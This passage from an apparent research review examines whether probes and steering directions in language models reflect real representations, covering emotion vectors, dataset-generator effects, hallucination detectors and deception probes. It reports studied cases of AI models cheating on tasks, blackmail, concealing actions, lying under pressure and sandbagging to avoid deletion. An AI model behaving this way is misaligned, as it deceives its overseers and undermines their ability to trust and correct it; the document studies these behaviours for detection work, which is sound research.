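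The highest-scoring tokens gave more mixed results. Whole passages usually fit the emotion, although a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". But for 90 of the 171 emotions (53 percent), the single strongest token was a number, a punctuation mark, a function word or blank space. For random directions the share was higher, at 66 percent, so the emotion directions do respond to content.

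The directions were also not just detecting their own names. Of the 3,420 documents in the emotions' top 20s, 148 contained the emotion word, and that word was the strongest token in only nine. This doesn't rule out Barenholtz's lexical explanation, because word associations are spread over the whole passage.

### From decoding to representation

Barenholtz's result shows that a method with no access to the model can identify emotions in stories about new topics, even when the stories never name the emotion, by relying on other words. A probe that passes the same test therefore doesn't prove that the model represents the emotion as a concept. The usual argument concludes that it does, because the probe can't be relying on the emotion word.

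Bayes' rule shows how much damage this does. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the model represents the emotion in some way that goes beyond associations between words, and let $D$ be the observation that decoding succeeds. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(\neg R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \neg R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}.$$

Decoding should succeed if $R$ is true, but if word associations are enough for the same success, it should also succeed if $R$ is false. The first fraction on the right is then close to 1, so the observation barely changes the odds. A matching baseline is also no evidence against $R$, since a model with a rich concept of desperation would pass the test too. Barenholtz makes the same point and does not claim that language models lack such representations.

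The n-gram classifiers for harmful prompts had the same effect on claims about harm. Static vectors are a stronger baseline because a classifier that uses them can generalise to related words missing from the training examples.

The objection is weaker in Claude's case for two reasons. First, nobody has compared the baseline with the probe on the original stories. If Claude's activations did far better, the obvious candidate explanation would be that Claude reads words in context. Second, calling the baseline's information "just the words" is misleading. GloVe's vectors summarise six billion tokens of text, and the knowledge that arrest, unemployment and divorce go with desperation comes from that text rather than from the story. A defender of the original study could reasonably call this a simple representation of an emotion concept. But given the baseline's results, we can't infer that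 successful decoding requires anything more elaborate.

Barenholtz proposes judging a model's advantage over static vectors by its kind as well as its size. For example, Llama-2-7B's activations for place names explained about 88 percent of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude, while static vectors explained roughly half. But most of the gain came from placing them in the right country. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35. An equivalent analysis for emotion would test whether a model's activations only sort stories into broad groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant, more reliably than static vectors do, or also distinguish fear from worry when the vocabulary is the same.

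Human-written text gives some independent support for the geometry. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found valence and arousal axes in three open models, using directions from GoEmotions. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also report representations organised by valence and arousal, without using emotion stories. The pattern evidently doesn't depend on Claude's fiction. But people's vocabulary has the same structure, so these studies don't show how much of that structure a model adds.

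### What steering can settle

The blackmail result is harder than the decoding result to attribute to the prompts' words alone, because changing a direction in Claude's activations changed what Claude did. Claude's later computation must therefore be sensitive to that direction. What the direction represents is still disputed, since a vector that combines several things can change behaviour through any of them.

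Sun, Yan and their co-authors propose that steering works by making certain words more likely. They found that the tokens typical of refusing and of complying lie in different parts of the valence-arousal space, so moving along an emotion axis directly raises the probability of one set. This could explain changes in refusal and sycophancy. It explains less well one of the original findings, which Peiris highlights. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more often on tasks, but its output showed no signs of desperation.

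Peiris suggests that the directions represent situations. People usually feel desperate when they are running out of options, so a direction computed from stories about desperate characters will partly encode having few options left. The ban on emotion words may make this worse, because the generator has to convey the feeling partly through circumstances. Pairing every emotion with every topic doesn't solve the problem, because a desperate tenant and a calm tenant may both have received an eviction notice, but the desperate one probably has nowhere else to go.

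On this view, Claude cheats because it is continuing a story about someone with no good options, and the emotion is incidental. Peiris argues that the composed output supports this, because real desperation should have been visible. That inference seems hasty, since people can act desperately without sounding desperate. Steering Claude away from "calm" also increased cheating, and in that case the text was agitated, with capital letters and interrupted sentences.

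The two readings lead to different predictions in other cases. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder but did not report scores along the emotion directions. Peiris argues that if those scores did not change while features for concealment were active, the emotion directions would be missing whatever mattered most. The test seems fair, although unchanged scores would show only that concealment isn't emotional, and the directions could still track emotion in other episodes.

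Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but deny that it has functional emotions. They argue that fear in people also narrows attention and speeds up decisions, while the study shows only changes in output. That fairly describes what Sofroniew and colleagues measured. But Goldenberg and Gross also claim that Claude's processing doesn't change in these ways, mainly because the structure of its computation is fixed. A fixed structure can still weigh its inputs very differently from one text to the next, so researchers would need to measure this too.

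*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses. The researchers studied two small Qwen models and computed directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a dataset of text written by people. A classifier given only a tweet's eight emotion scores distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.7 percent accuracy for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 90.7 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations while the models themselves classified tweets. As a control, they removed random sets of directions, adjusting the strength so that both changes were equally large.

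Removing the emotion directions lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions did. On film reviews, the difference was under 0.7 points for both models and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each experiment used 600 examples, and the researchers describe both as exploratory. The models may also hold the same information in other directions, so removing one copy could do little harm even if they normally use it. Still, scores that predict sentiment about nine times in ten made only a one- or two-point difference when the researchers tested whether the models relied on them.

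## Does the result change when a different model writes the text?

Researchers can directly measure a generator's effect on a result by having a different model write the text while keeping the studied model and the method the same. Few have done this, but the problem that conclusions about a model's internals can depend on the dataset existed before generated prompts.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each number as a neuron. They guessed what each neuron detects by reading the ten sentences that activated it most strongly.

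For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora all asked about the meaning of a song. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern alone would have made a convincing label for the neuron. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The published counts cover only 25 sets of sentences, so this average probably comes from far fewer than 25 neurons. Random directions produced patterns 82 percent of the time and neurons 80 percent, compared with 14 percent for randomly chosen sentences.

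The researchers' main explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common, and those neighbours differ between datasets. Some directions have a consistent meaning only within one dataset's region. To measure this, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since the chance rate for just one dataset is 1.7 percent, so a few directions do seem to keep their meaning across datasets.

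People wrote most of those texts, and the collections differed in subject as well as style. Texts that two models write from the same prompt should differ less. A difference of means also uses every text in the dataset, so it may change less from one set of texts to another than a label based on the ten most extreme sentences.

### Two models read each other's stories

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben and colleagues tested this with emotion stories written by Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used a crossed design, in which each model read both its own stories and the other's, to separate the effect of the model that wrote the text from that of the model reading it. At every layer, they correlated the first principal component of the 171 emotion directions with human ratings of valence, and the second with human ratings of arousal. The table gives the highest correlation at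 any layer.

| Studied model | Valence, Apertus stories | Valence, Gemma stories | Arousal, Apertus stories | Arousal, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Valence came through strongly in all four combinations. For arousal, three simple comparisons separate the possible causes:

$$\text{stories: } \frac{0.45+0.41}{2}-\frac{0.17+0.21}{2}=0.43-0.19=0.24$$

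$$\text{studied model: } \frac{0.21+0.41}{2}-\frac{0.17+0.45}{2}=0.31-0.31=0$$

$$\text{own stories: } \frac{0.17+0.41}{2}-\frac{0.45+0.21}{2}=0.29-0.33=-0.04$$

Switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's raised the peak correlation by 0.24 on average. Switching the studied model made no difference, and using a model's own stories gave no additional gain. For valence, the corresponding differences were 0.04 for the stories, 0.07 for the studied model and zero for using a model's own stories.

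When each model read its own stories, the peak arousal correlation was 0.17 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. The crossed design, in which each model also read the other's stories, shows that this difference came from the stories. Without it, the researchers could easily have concluded that Gemma represents arousal more clearly.

#### What the peaks hide

The researchers' layer-by-layer values include two arousal peaks slightly higher than those in the text of their paper, 0.209 for Apertus and 0.425 for Gemma, each on its own stories. With these values, the three effects are 0.23, −0.01 and −0.01, so the conclusion does not change.

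A bigger concern is that each number is a maximum over 31 or 40 layers. With 171 emotions, a component unrelated to arousal would have an absolute correlation of around 0.08 at a typical layer, and the largest of many such values could reach 0.15 or more by chance. The peaks on Apertus's stories may therefore be little more than noise. But the effect of the stories doesn't depend on picking the best layer. From layers 23 to 30, Apertus's correlation stayed between 0.34 and 0.45 on Gemma's stories and never exceeded 0.15 on its own stories.

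For valence, taking the maximum hides how much the result at a given layer depends on which model wrote the stories. At layer 12 of Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation was 0.77 on Gemma's stories and 0.06 on Apertus's. At layer 20 of Apertus, it was 0.20 on Gemma's stories and 0.62 on Apertus's. A researcher who had chosen either layer in advance would have found valence with one model's stories and little or none with the other's. At layer 28 of Gemma-4-E4B, which matches the depth used in the original study of Claude, the correlation was at most 0.10 with either set of stories, although it reached 0.83 at layer 16 of the same model.

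These correlations are also with only one component. If arousal accounts for less of the variation in Apertus's stories, it could still be in the activations, but in the third or fourth component. The result shows that the choice of stories affects how prominent arousal is, but it doesn't show whether a probe could find it.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma writes stories with more variation in intensity and more physical signs of arousal, but they did not analyse the text. Other factors could also explain the result. Apertus's stories were longer, averaging about 215 words compared with 144, and their lengths varied more. Each generator also seems to have supplied its own 40 neutral stories for the cleaning step, so changing the generator changed what the researchers subtracted as well as what they averaged. With only nine stories per emotion, one unusual story can noticeably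 shift a direction.

The researchers also describe the overall arrangement of emotions as independent of the stories. They base this on centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors have a similar arrangement. They compared layers with one another within each set of stories and found similar patterns for both sets. To support the claim, they would need to compare the directions from Apertus's stories with those from Gemma's at the same layer, and they don't report that comparison.

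Neither generator is a frontier model, so the experiment can't show how much the choice between models such as Claude and GPT would matter. The closest comparison is with Hollowell, who used stories by Claude and found an arousal correlation of 0.67 in Gemma 2 27B, well above 0.45. Better writing could be the reason. But Hollowell also studied a larger model and used a different set of human ratings and 1,200 stories per emotion, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

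### Steering with prompts from weaker generators

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In an ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time), *PERSONA* replaced the model that writes the contrasting system prompts and then steered LLaMA-3-8B with the resulting directions. GPT-4o rated each steered response from 1 to 5. The score for a personality dimension is the sum of the ratings for its two ends, so the maximum is 10.

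| Writer of the system prompts | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

*PERSONA* concludes that the method doesn't depend on a frontier generator, which is right in a practical sense. Even when the smallest Qwen model wrote the text, the resulting directions scored higher than a simple one-adjective prompt (8.39) and an older steering method (8.20), though that Qwen model is far weaker than the model the text was written for.

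The scores fall with each step down in generator size. The average rating was 4.80 out of 5 with Claude's prompts and about 4.47 with those of the smallest Qwen model. If every rating were a 4 or a 5, that drop would mean the share of 4s rose from 20 percent to a little over half. With Claude's prompts, the method beat two other methods that need no training, both of which scored 9.43. With any of the Qwen generators, it would have ranked below both. The ablation includes no measure of spread, so the smaller drops could be noise, but the consistent order makes that less likely for the whole decline.

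When scores are this close to the maximum, a better direction can barely raise them. The problem is worse for traits that a model already has. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, responses scored 93.5 out of 100 for dependability before steering and 93.7 after it, so almost any direction that didn't break the model would have seemed to produce dependability. Several of the ten traits have scores near the maximum, so an average over all ten understates how much the generators differ on the others.

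A high steering score also doesn't show what else a direction contains. The mostly stylistic direction $u + 2.4w$ from the worked example could score highly if the judge rates only the concept. *PERSONA* reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B towards inventiveness also raised the success rate of harmful requests from 25.3 to 29.8 percent, while steering towards consistency lowered it to 20.5 percent. Inventive characters may be more willing to go along with such requests, or Claude's prompts for inventiveness may also have encouraged the model to ignore rules. Repeating the safety test with each generator's directions, or comparing those directions by cosine similarity, would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablation gives only the personality scores.

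The test was also limited because, as described, it changed only the system prompts, and LLaMA still wrote the responses. A generator's habits could affect the results much more in the emotion studies, where the studied model only reads the text.

### Four generators, four studied models and three concepts

The largest crossed experiment is Checkervarty's, in which larger models wrote the text used to study smaller ones. The four generators were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. The studied models were Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Probes were trained to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction.

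Checkervarty tested the probes on 6,462 conversations, divided by type into 14 evaluation sets. The high-stakes sets, for example, cover chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues and exchanges in which a model calls software tools. The six instruction sets each cover a different failure, such as refusing for no reason or contradicting a document the user supplied. In these six sets, the good and bad replies answer the same user message, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the topic.

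Every generator wrote one dataset from a general prompt, which only defined the concept, and another from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. The main question was how many generated conversations a probe needs. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them and fitted a curve to the AUROC:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training conversations, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. When $n = m$, the fraction is half of $U - L$, so $m$ is the number of conversations needed for half the possible gain. The median $m$ on Gemma-3-27B was 22 for both high stakes and harm, but 164 for instruction following.

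#### A small average effect and large differences

Checkervarty then used 383 curves to calculate how much of the variance in these quantities each factor explains. The ranges depend on the order in which the factors enter the analysis.

| Factor | Half-gain size $m$, all concepts | Half-gain size $m$, instruction only | Final level $U$, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set, including its concept | 42–45% | 20–21% | 27% |
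| Generator | 3–5% | 22–25% | 0% |
| Studied model | 1–2% | 1–2% | 7–9% |
| Level of prompt detail | 0% | 0–1% | 6% |

Generator, studied model and prompt detail together explain less than 10 percent of the variance in how much data a probe needs. Taken alone, that figure suggests that researchers can use whichever generator is convenient. But for instruction following, the generator matters as much as the evaluation set does, and the AUROC values show large differences. These are for Gemma-3-27B with detailed prompts:

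| Generator | High stakes, 590 conversations | Harm, 590 | Instruction, 80 | Instruction, 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.948 | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.724 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.896 | 0.695 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.602 | 0.710 |

Llama was the best generator for high stakes and the worst for harm. For instruction following, it was the best with 80 conversations, but DeepSeek overtook it with 590. Nemotron was the worst for instruction following with both 80 and 590 conversations, even though it was the largest generator by its stated size.

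The two tables are compatible because the first measures average effects. A generator that is good for one concept and bad for another can have an average effect near zero, and the difference between concepts then counts as unexplained variance. About half the variance in $m$ is unexplained, and random variation between samples accounts for less than half of that. The analysis also leaves out the 68 curves that rose by less than 0.02, 49 of which came from instruction datasets where the probe never beat chance. Datasets that teach a probe nothing are a generator's worst failures, so leaving them out could make generators look more alike than they are.

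The zero for the final level also needs careful interpretation, because $U$ estimates where a curve would end with unlimited data, and Nemotron's instruction curve was still rising at 590. At that point, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 or 0.93, depending on the generator.

More data from the same generator doesn't always help. With general prompts, the score of the instruction probe trained on Llama's conversations fell from 0.778 at 80 conversations to 0.712 at 590, possibly because the probe had learned more about how Llama writes, but Checkervarty didn't test this.

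Mixing generators does not reliably solve the problem either. Combining conversations from all four improved the high-stakes probes and made little difference to the harm probes. For instruction following, the combination did worse than Llama's conversations alone on four of the six evaluation sets. Removing the examples whose words made them easiest to classify had no measurable effect, though Checkervarty tried this only on datasets built from attempts to fool the probe.

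#### Generated and real examples of the same kind

For each evaluation set, Checkervarty also trained one probe on generated conversations of the same kind and another on real conversations from the same source as the set. The median final level of the probes trained on generated conversations was 0.84 for instruction following, 0.95 for high stakes and 0.96 for harm. For those trained on real conversations, the median was 0.99 to 1.00.

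According to the fitted curves, writing more conversations of the same kind would not close this gap, but changing the prompt sometimes did. For six of the evaluation sets, Claude Opus 5 wrote five different prompts after reading examples, and DeepSeek wrote 600 conversations from each. The best and worst prompts differed by 0.23 in AUROC on one set and by only 0.01 on another. The improvement is partly a product of the set-up, since Claude had read the evaluation conversations. Still, the results show that the prompt can matter as much as the choice of generator.

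Some of the "real" conversations contain template refusals or replies that a model had rewritten, so the gap doesn't purely reflect a difference between human and model writing. The real training examples also came from the same sources as the test examples, so a probe could use quirks of those sources, such as the wording of the template. Some of the advantage of real text therefore comes from training and testing on matching data.

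#### Smaller studied models

The order of the concepts was the same on all four studied models. High-stakes probes came within 0.04 of their final measured AUROC after 110 conversations on every model, while instruction probes on Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-8B were still improving after 350. But probes on smaller models had lower AUROC and often needed more data. Ten of the smaller models' 18 average curves were still rising at 590 conversations, compared with two of 12 for Gemma-3-27B with detailed prompts.

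On Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction probe barely worked, gaining only 0.06 as the number of conversations rose from 10 to 590. The model may not represent whether a reply follows an instruction, or may do so at a different layer from the one Checkervarty read. It may also fail to follow conversations written by models at least 70 times its size. Training a probe on real conversations in the same model would show whether the generated text caused the poor result.

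#### Whether one kind of conversation covers another

Checkervarty tested whether instruction following needs more data simply because it has six kinds of conversation, while the other two concepts have four each. The test compared probes trained on one kind of conversation, on the whole dataset, and on the dataset without that kind. Probes trained only on the kind they were tested on needed a median of 11 generated conversations to reach half their gain for instruction following and 7 for the other two concepts, so the individual kinds were about equally easy to learn.

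The concepts differed in how well examples of one kind substituted for examples of another. Without any examples of the target kind, high-stakes probes kept 95 percent of the improvement from the full dataset, while instruction probes kept 67 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this difference in coverage accounts for 79 percent of the gap between how much data instruction following needs and how much the other concepts need, and for 66 percent when the conversations are real. If real text shows the same pattern, the generator's habits can't explain it.

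In a related test, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of generated example and tested it on the other kinds, first in the same generator's text and then in the real evaluation conversations. The comparison shows how much testing on the same generator's text can inflate a probe's results.

| Concept | Trained on generated text, tested on other generated kinds | Trained on generated text, tested on evaluation conversations | Trained on real text, tested on evaluation conversations |
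|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Harm | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Probes scored 0.13 to 0.18 higher on the generator's own text than on the evaluation conversations, so testing on generated text overstated how well they would transfer. One plausible reason is that a generator's different kinds of conversation have more in common than real ones do. However, when a probe had to handle unfamiliar kinds of real conversation, training on one generated kind worked almost as well as training on one real kind, except for high stakes.

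This matters for Checkervarty's practical advice, which is to estimate the data a concept needs from generated text alone. If a concept has $K$ kinds and the transfer AUROC between them is $T$, the whole dataset should need about

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many conversations as a single kind. For instruction following, the generated text gives $T = 0.80$ and $\hat{R} = 3.0$, but the measured multiple was 6.3. The real conversations give $T = 0.59$ and $\hat{R} = 5.1$, much closer to the measured 4.7. A researcher who relied on generated text would have budgeted for about half the data needed.

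Checkervarty's results mostly concern how accurately a probe classifies, and accuracy can stay the same when the probe's direction changes. Checkervarty also computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of conversation. For all three concepts, these directions were nearly orthogonal to one another, yet the high-stakes direction from one generated kind classified the other generated kinds with an AUROC of 0.95. If a second generator wrote more medical records and fewer chatbot conversations, the combined direction could therefore change a lot with little effect on the probe's score. That wouldn't matter to a researcher who only wants to flag risky conversations, but it could mislead one who wants to compare the direction with others or say what it represents.

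## Do the findings hold for a smaller model's own behaviour?

Checkervarty's instruction probe barely worked on Llama-3.2-1B, but that result doesn't show how the small model would behave when writing its own replies, or whether it could follow the conversations at all. The text a model reads in experiments like this may differ from what it would write, and a strong generator may describe things that a smaller model can't understand or do. Solving one of these problems can leave the other unsolved. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model may write its own reply to a subtle blackmail scenario without understanding what the scenario is about.

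### Reading a lie and writing one

A language model computes the same activations for a given sequence of tokens whether it wrote them or a researcher pasted them in. But the studied model mostly writes words to which it assigns high probability, while another model's text may contain phrases and mistakes that the studied model would almost never produce. A probe fitted on the other model's text may therefore depend on features that are rare in the studied model's own text.

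*AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Google's Gemini, working as an agent with software tools, through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activations detected Gemini's falsifications with an AUROC of 0.979. GLM hadn't written the falsifications, so the probe must have used the way GLM processes deceptive text, or something that accompanies deception in these transcripts. The result therefore reveals little about what happens inside GLM when GLM itself deceives. Such a probe may still be useful for auditing, although this one found only 18.9 percent of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns.

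### Constructed and natural hallucinations

An early test of the gap between reading and writing used hallucinations, here meaning statements that the source material doesn't support. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. The natural hallucinations were the parts of its responses that annotators marked as unsupported.

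Llama wrote none of the constructed examples, and ChatGPT helped with only one of the three datasets. For the summaries, people had edited human-written text to introduce errors. For the conversations, ChatGPT altered the given fact so that an existing human reply no longer matched it, and the researchers had to correct many of its attempts. For the restaurants, the researchers removed or swapped attributes at random and checked the results.

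The researchers scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinations) and recall (the share of hallucinations flagged). F1 needs a baseline because it depends on how common hallucinations are. If a share $h$ of responses contain one, a classifier that flags everything has precision $h$ and recall 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1+h}.$$

The baseline in the table is a random guesser whose flagging rate the researchers tuned for the best F1. For the restaurant descriptions, $h$ was 0.54, so a guesser with no skill can reach an F1 of 0.70.

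| Task | Natural to natural | Constructed to natural | Random baseline, natural | Natural to constructed | Constructed to constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe trained on constructed restaurant errors scored 0.99 on other constructed errors, but did no better than random guessing on Llama's real errors. The conversation probe did only slightly better than guessing. The summary probe's performance dropped less, even though its constructed training set was smaller than the natural one.

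Training on natural errors and testing on constructed ones worked well for two of the tasks, so the constructed errors may be less varied or more obvious. For summaries, the F1 was only 0.17. The researchers suspect that a difference in annotation instructions caused this, but a badly placed threshold could also produce such a low score.

The constructed examples differed from the natural ones both in who wrote the response and in how the error arose. A further experiment suggests that authorship matters less. CH-Wang and colleagues fed the 13B model's responses to the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, trained probes on those models, and found no significant difference in detection. But the three models are closely related, so this is a weak test of whether authorship matters.

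Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model's text detected other models' hallucinations nearly as well as that model's, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. *HACK* (2025), which classifies hallucinations partly by whether the model knows the right answer, found that probes did worse on a model's hallucinations when they were trained on data not specific to that model.

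The two findings may be compatible. Any capable reader could notice from the text that a named person or place is invented, but text from another model can't show whether the writer knew that what it wrote was false.

Constructed errors can be good enough for some purposes. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained text classifiers on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into scientific peer reviews. Performance changed little when other models inserted the test errors. One classifier found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1 percent, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinations written by people resembled those of models that describe images. Natural examples also have limits. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*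 (2025) reports near-random performance from probes outside their training data, so training on natural examples from one dataset doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on others.

### Lies in the models' own words

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so using the studied model's own responses should matter more for lies than for most behaviours. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, Anthropic, August 2026) tested whether earlier lie detectors had failed because they were trained on lies that the studied model hadn't told.

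The researchers asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance by casting the model as a family's publicist, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. In one of the 12 settings, the model faced deletion if it played chess too well and had to choose a move in a position with mate in two. The full dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

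They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer, with a single letter, whether they had lied. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so these detectors were not probes. They trained on half of the lie types and held out the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help.

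Training on the model's own responses was therefore not enough to produce a general lie detector. It may still have helped, since the researchers don't report a matched set of detectors trained only on other models' lies for comparison. The situations also came from researchers and existing benchmarks, so all lies of the same type shared a template even though the model wrote the answers.

Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay, but those trained on one kind of capability denial, involving ASCII characters, did transfer to deliberately bad chess. The chess result is ambiguous because the two settings look alike and also both involve pretending to be less able. The failure on roleplay is better evidence that the detectors had learned the form of a setting.

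The labels are also a problem. GPT-5, the judge model, changed about 25 percent of the original labels, and 46 percent for one form of sycophancy. The researchers define a lie as a statement that the model making it knows to be false, but they instructed the judge not to infer intent. GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60 to 100 percent across categories, with about ten transcripts checked in each. If "lie" means something slightly different in each setting, even a perfect detector of one kind of lie would score poorly on another.

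The models may also have been unable to report what they were fine-tuned to report. In one setting, a star beside an option swayed the model's answer, and the model then gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. The computation that produces the explanation may have no access to the star's influence. A probe doesn't rely on the model's self-reports, so it could succeed where these detectors failed, and the researchers leave that possibility open.

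### What a failed result can mean

The gap between what a generator can write and what a smaller model can follow matters most when an experiment finds nothing. *Caught in the Act* (2025) repeated the generation, filtering and probing for deception separately for each of six models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the probes were near chance on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but reached 0.8 to 0.9 on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The small model may not represent deception, may have misunderstood the task, or may have understood it but written arguments too poor to deceive anyone. Different checks can distinguish these explanations.

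| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The representation is missing | Train new probes on clear examples of the behaviour, at several layers | The probes fail although the model understands the prompts and performs the behaviour |
| The model did not understand the prompt | Ask factual questions about the scenario, then simplify the wording | The model answers wrongly, and the effect appears with simpler prompts |
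| The model cannot or will not perform the behaviour | Give a direct instruction and read the responses | The model understands the scenario, but its responses are refusals or failed attempts |

No single check is conclusive. A model may answer a question badly even though its activations contain the answer. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, a probe on a 2-billion-parameter model identified lies better than the model's own report did.

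Failed attempts can also change what a successful probe measures. Suppose a researcher tells a model to lie and it does so in a share $r$ of its responses. If the instruction shifts the average activation by $v$ and lying shifts it by a further $u$, the difference of means is

$$d = v + r\,u.$$

When a small model rarely succeeds in lying, $r$ is close to zero and the direction mostly reflects the instruction. Using a judge to discard failed lies brings $r$ close to 1 but does not remove the instruction's contribution, $v$.

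In Kumar's experiments, Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered factual questions after a system prompt told them to be honest or to lie. In 29 to 41 percent of the supposed lies, the model gave the correct answer anyway. On the 4B and 27B models, the probe separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as it separated real lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt. This is probably right, but the scores are too close to 1 to show whether lying has any additional effect. Comparing lies with correct answers under the same deceptive prompt would test this more directly.

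A probe can look more robust on a small model simply because the model fails to follow instructions. When Kumar told the models to answer as a pirate, a child or one of six other characters or styles, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.65 on the 1B model and 0.49 on the 27B model. The 1B model followed the style instructions poorly, so its text changed less. The 27B model's low score also depends on the layer, since a similar probe at another layer averaged about 0.92.

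### Deception probes across datasets

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In a later test, a researcher fed the 70B model's responses to five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The responses came from three datasets: roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). For each small model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

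Probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. When they were tested on a different dataset, the mean of 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on roleplaying scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. The roleplaying dialogues were free-form and the sandbagging responses were multiple-choice, which may have contributed to these low scores. Even the 1B model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the sandbagging dataset, which suggests that those responses contain a shortcut.

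This test leaves both gaps open because the small models wrote none of the responses and nobody checked whether they understood the scenarios. The researcher also didn't run the same set of transfer tests on the 70B model, so the results don't show that size caused the failure.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models. Its roleplaying probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the other test, so the reversed ranking is not a fixed property of the model. Yoo and Skapars read a deeper layer, and their datasets have different label counts, so the texts probably differed too.

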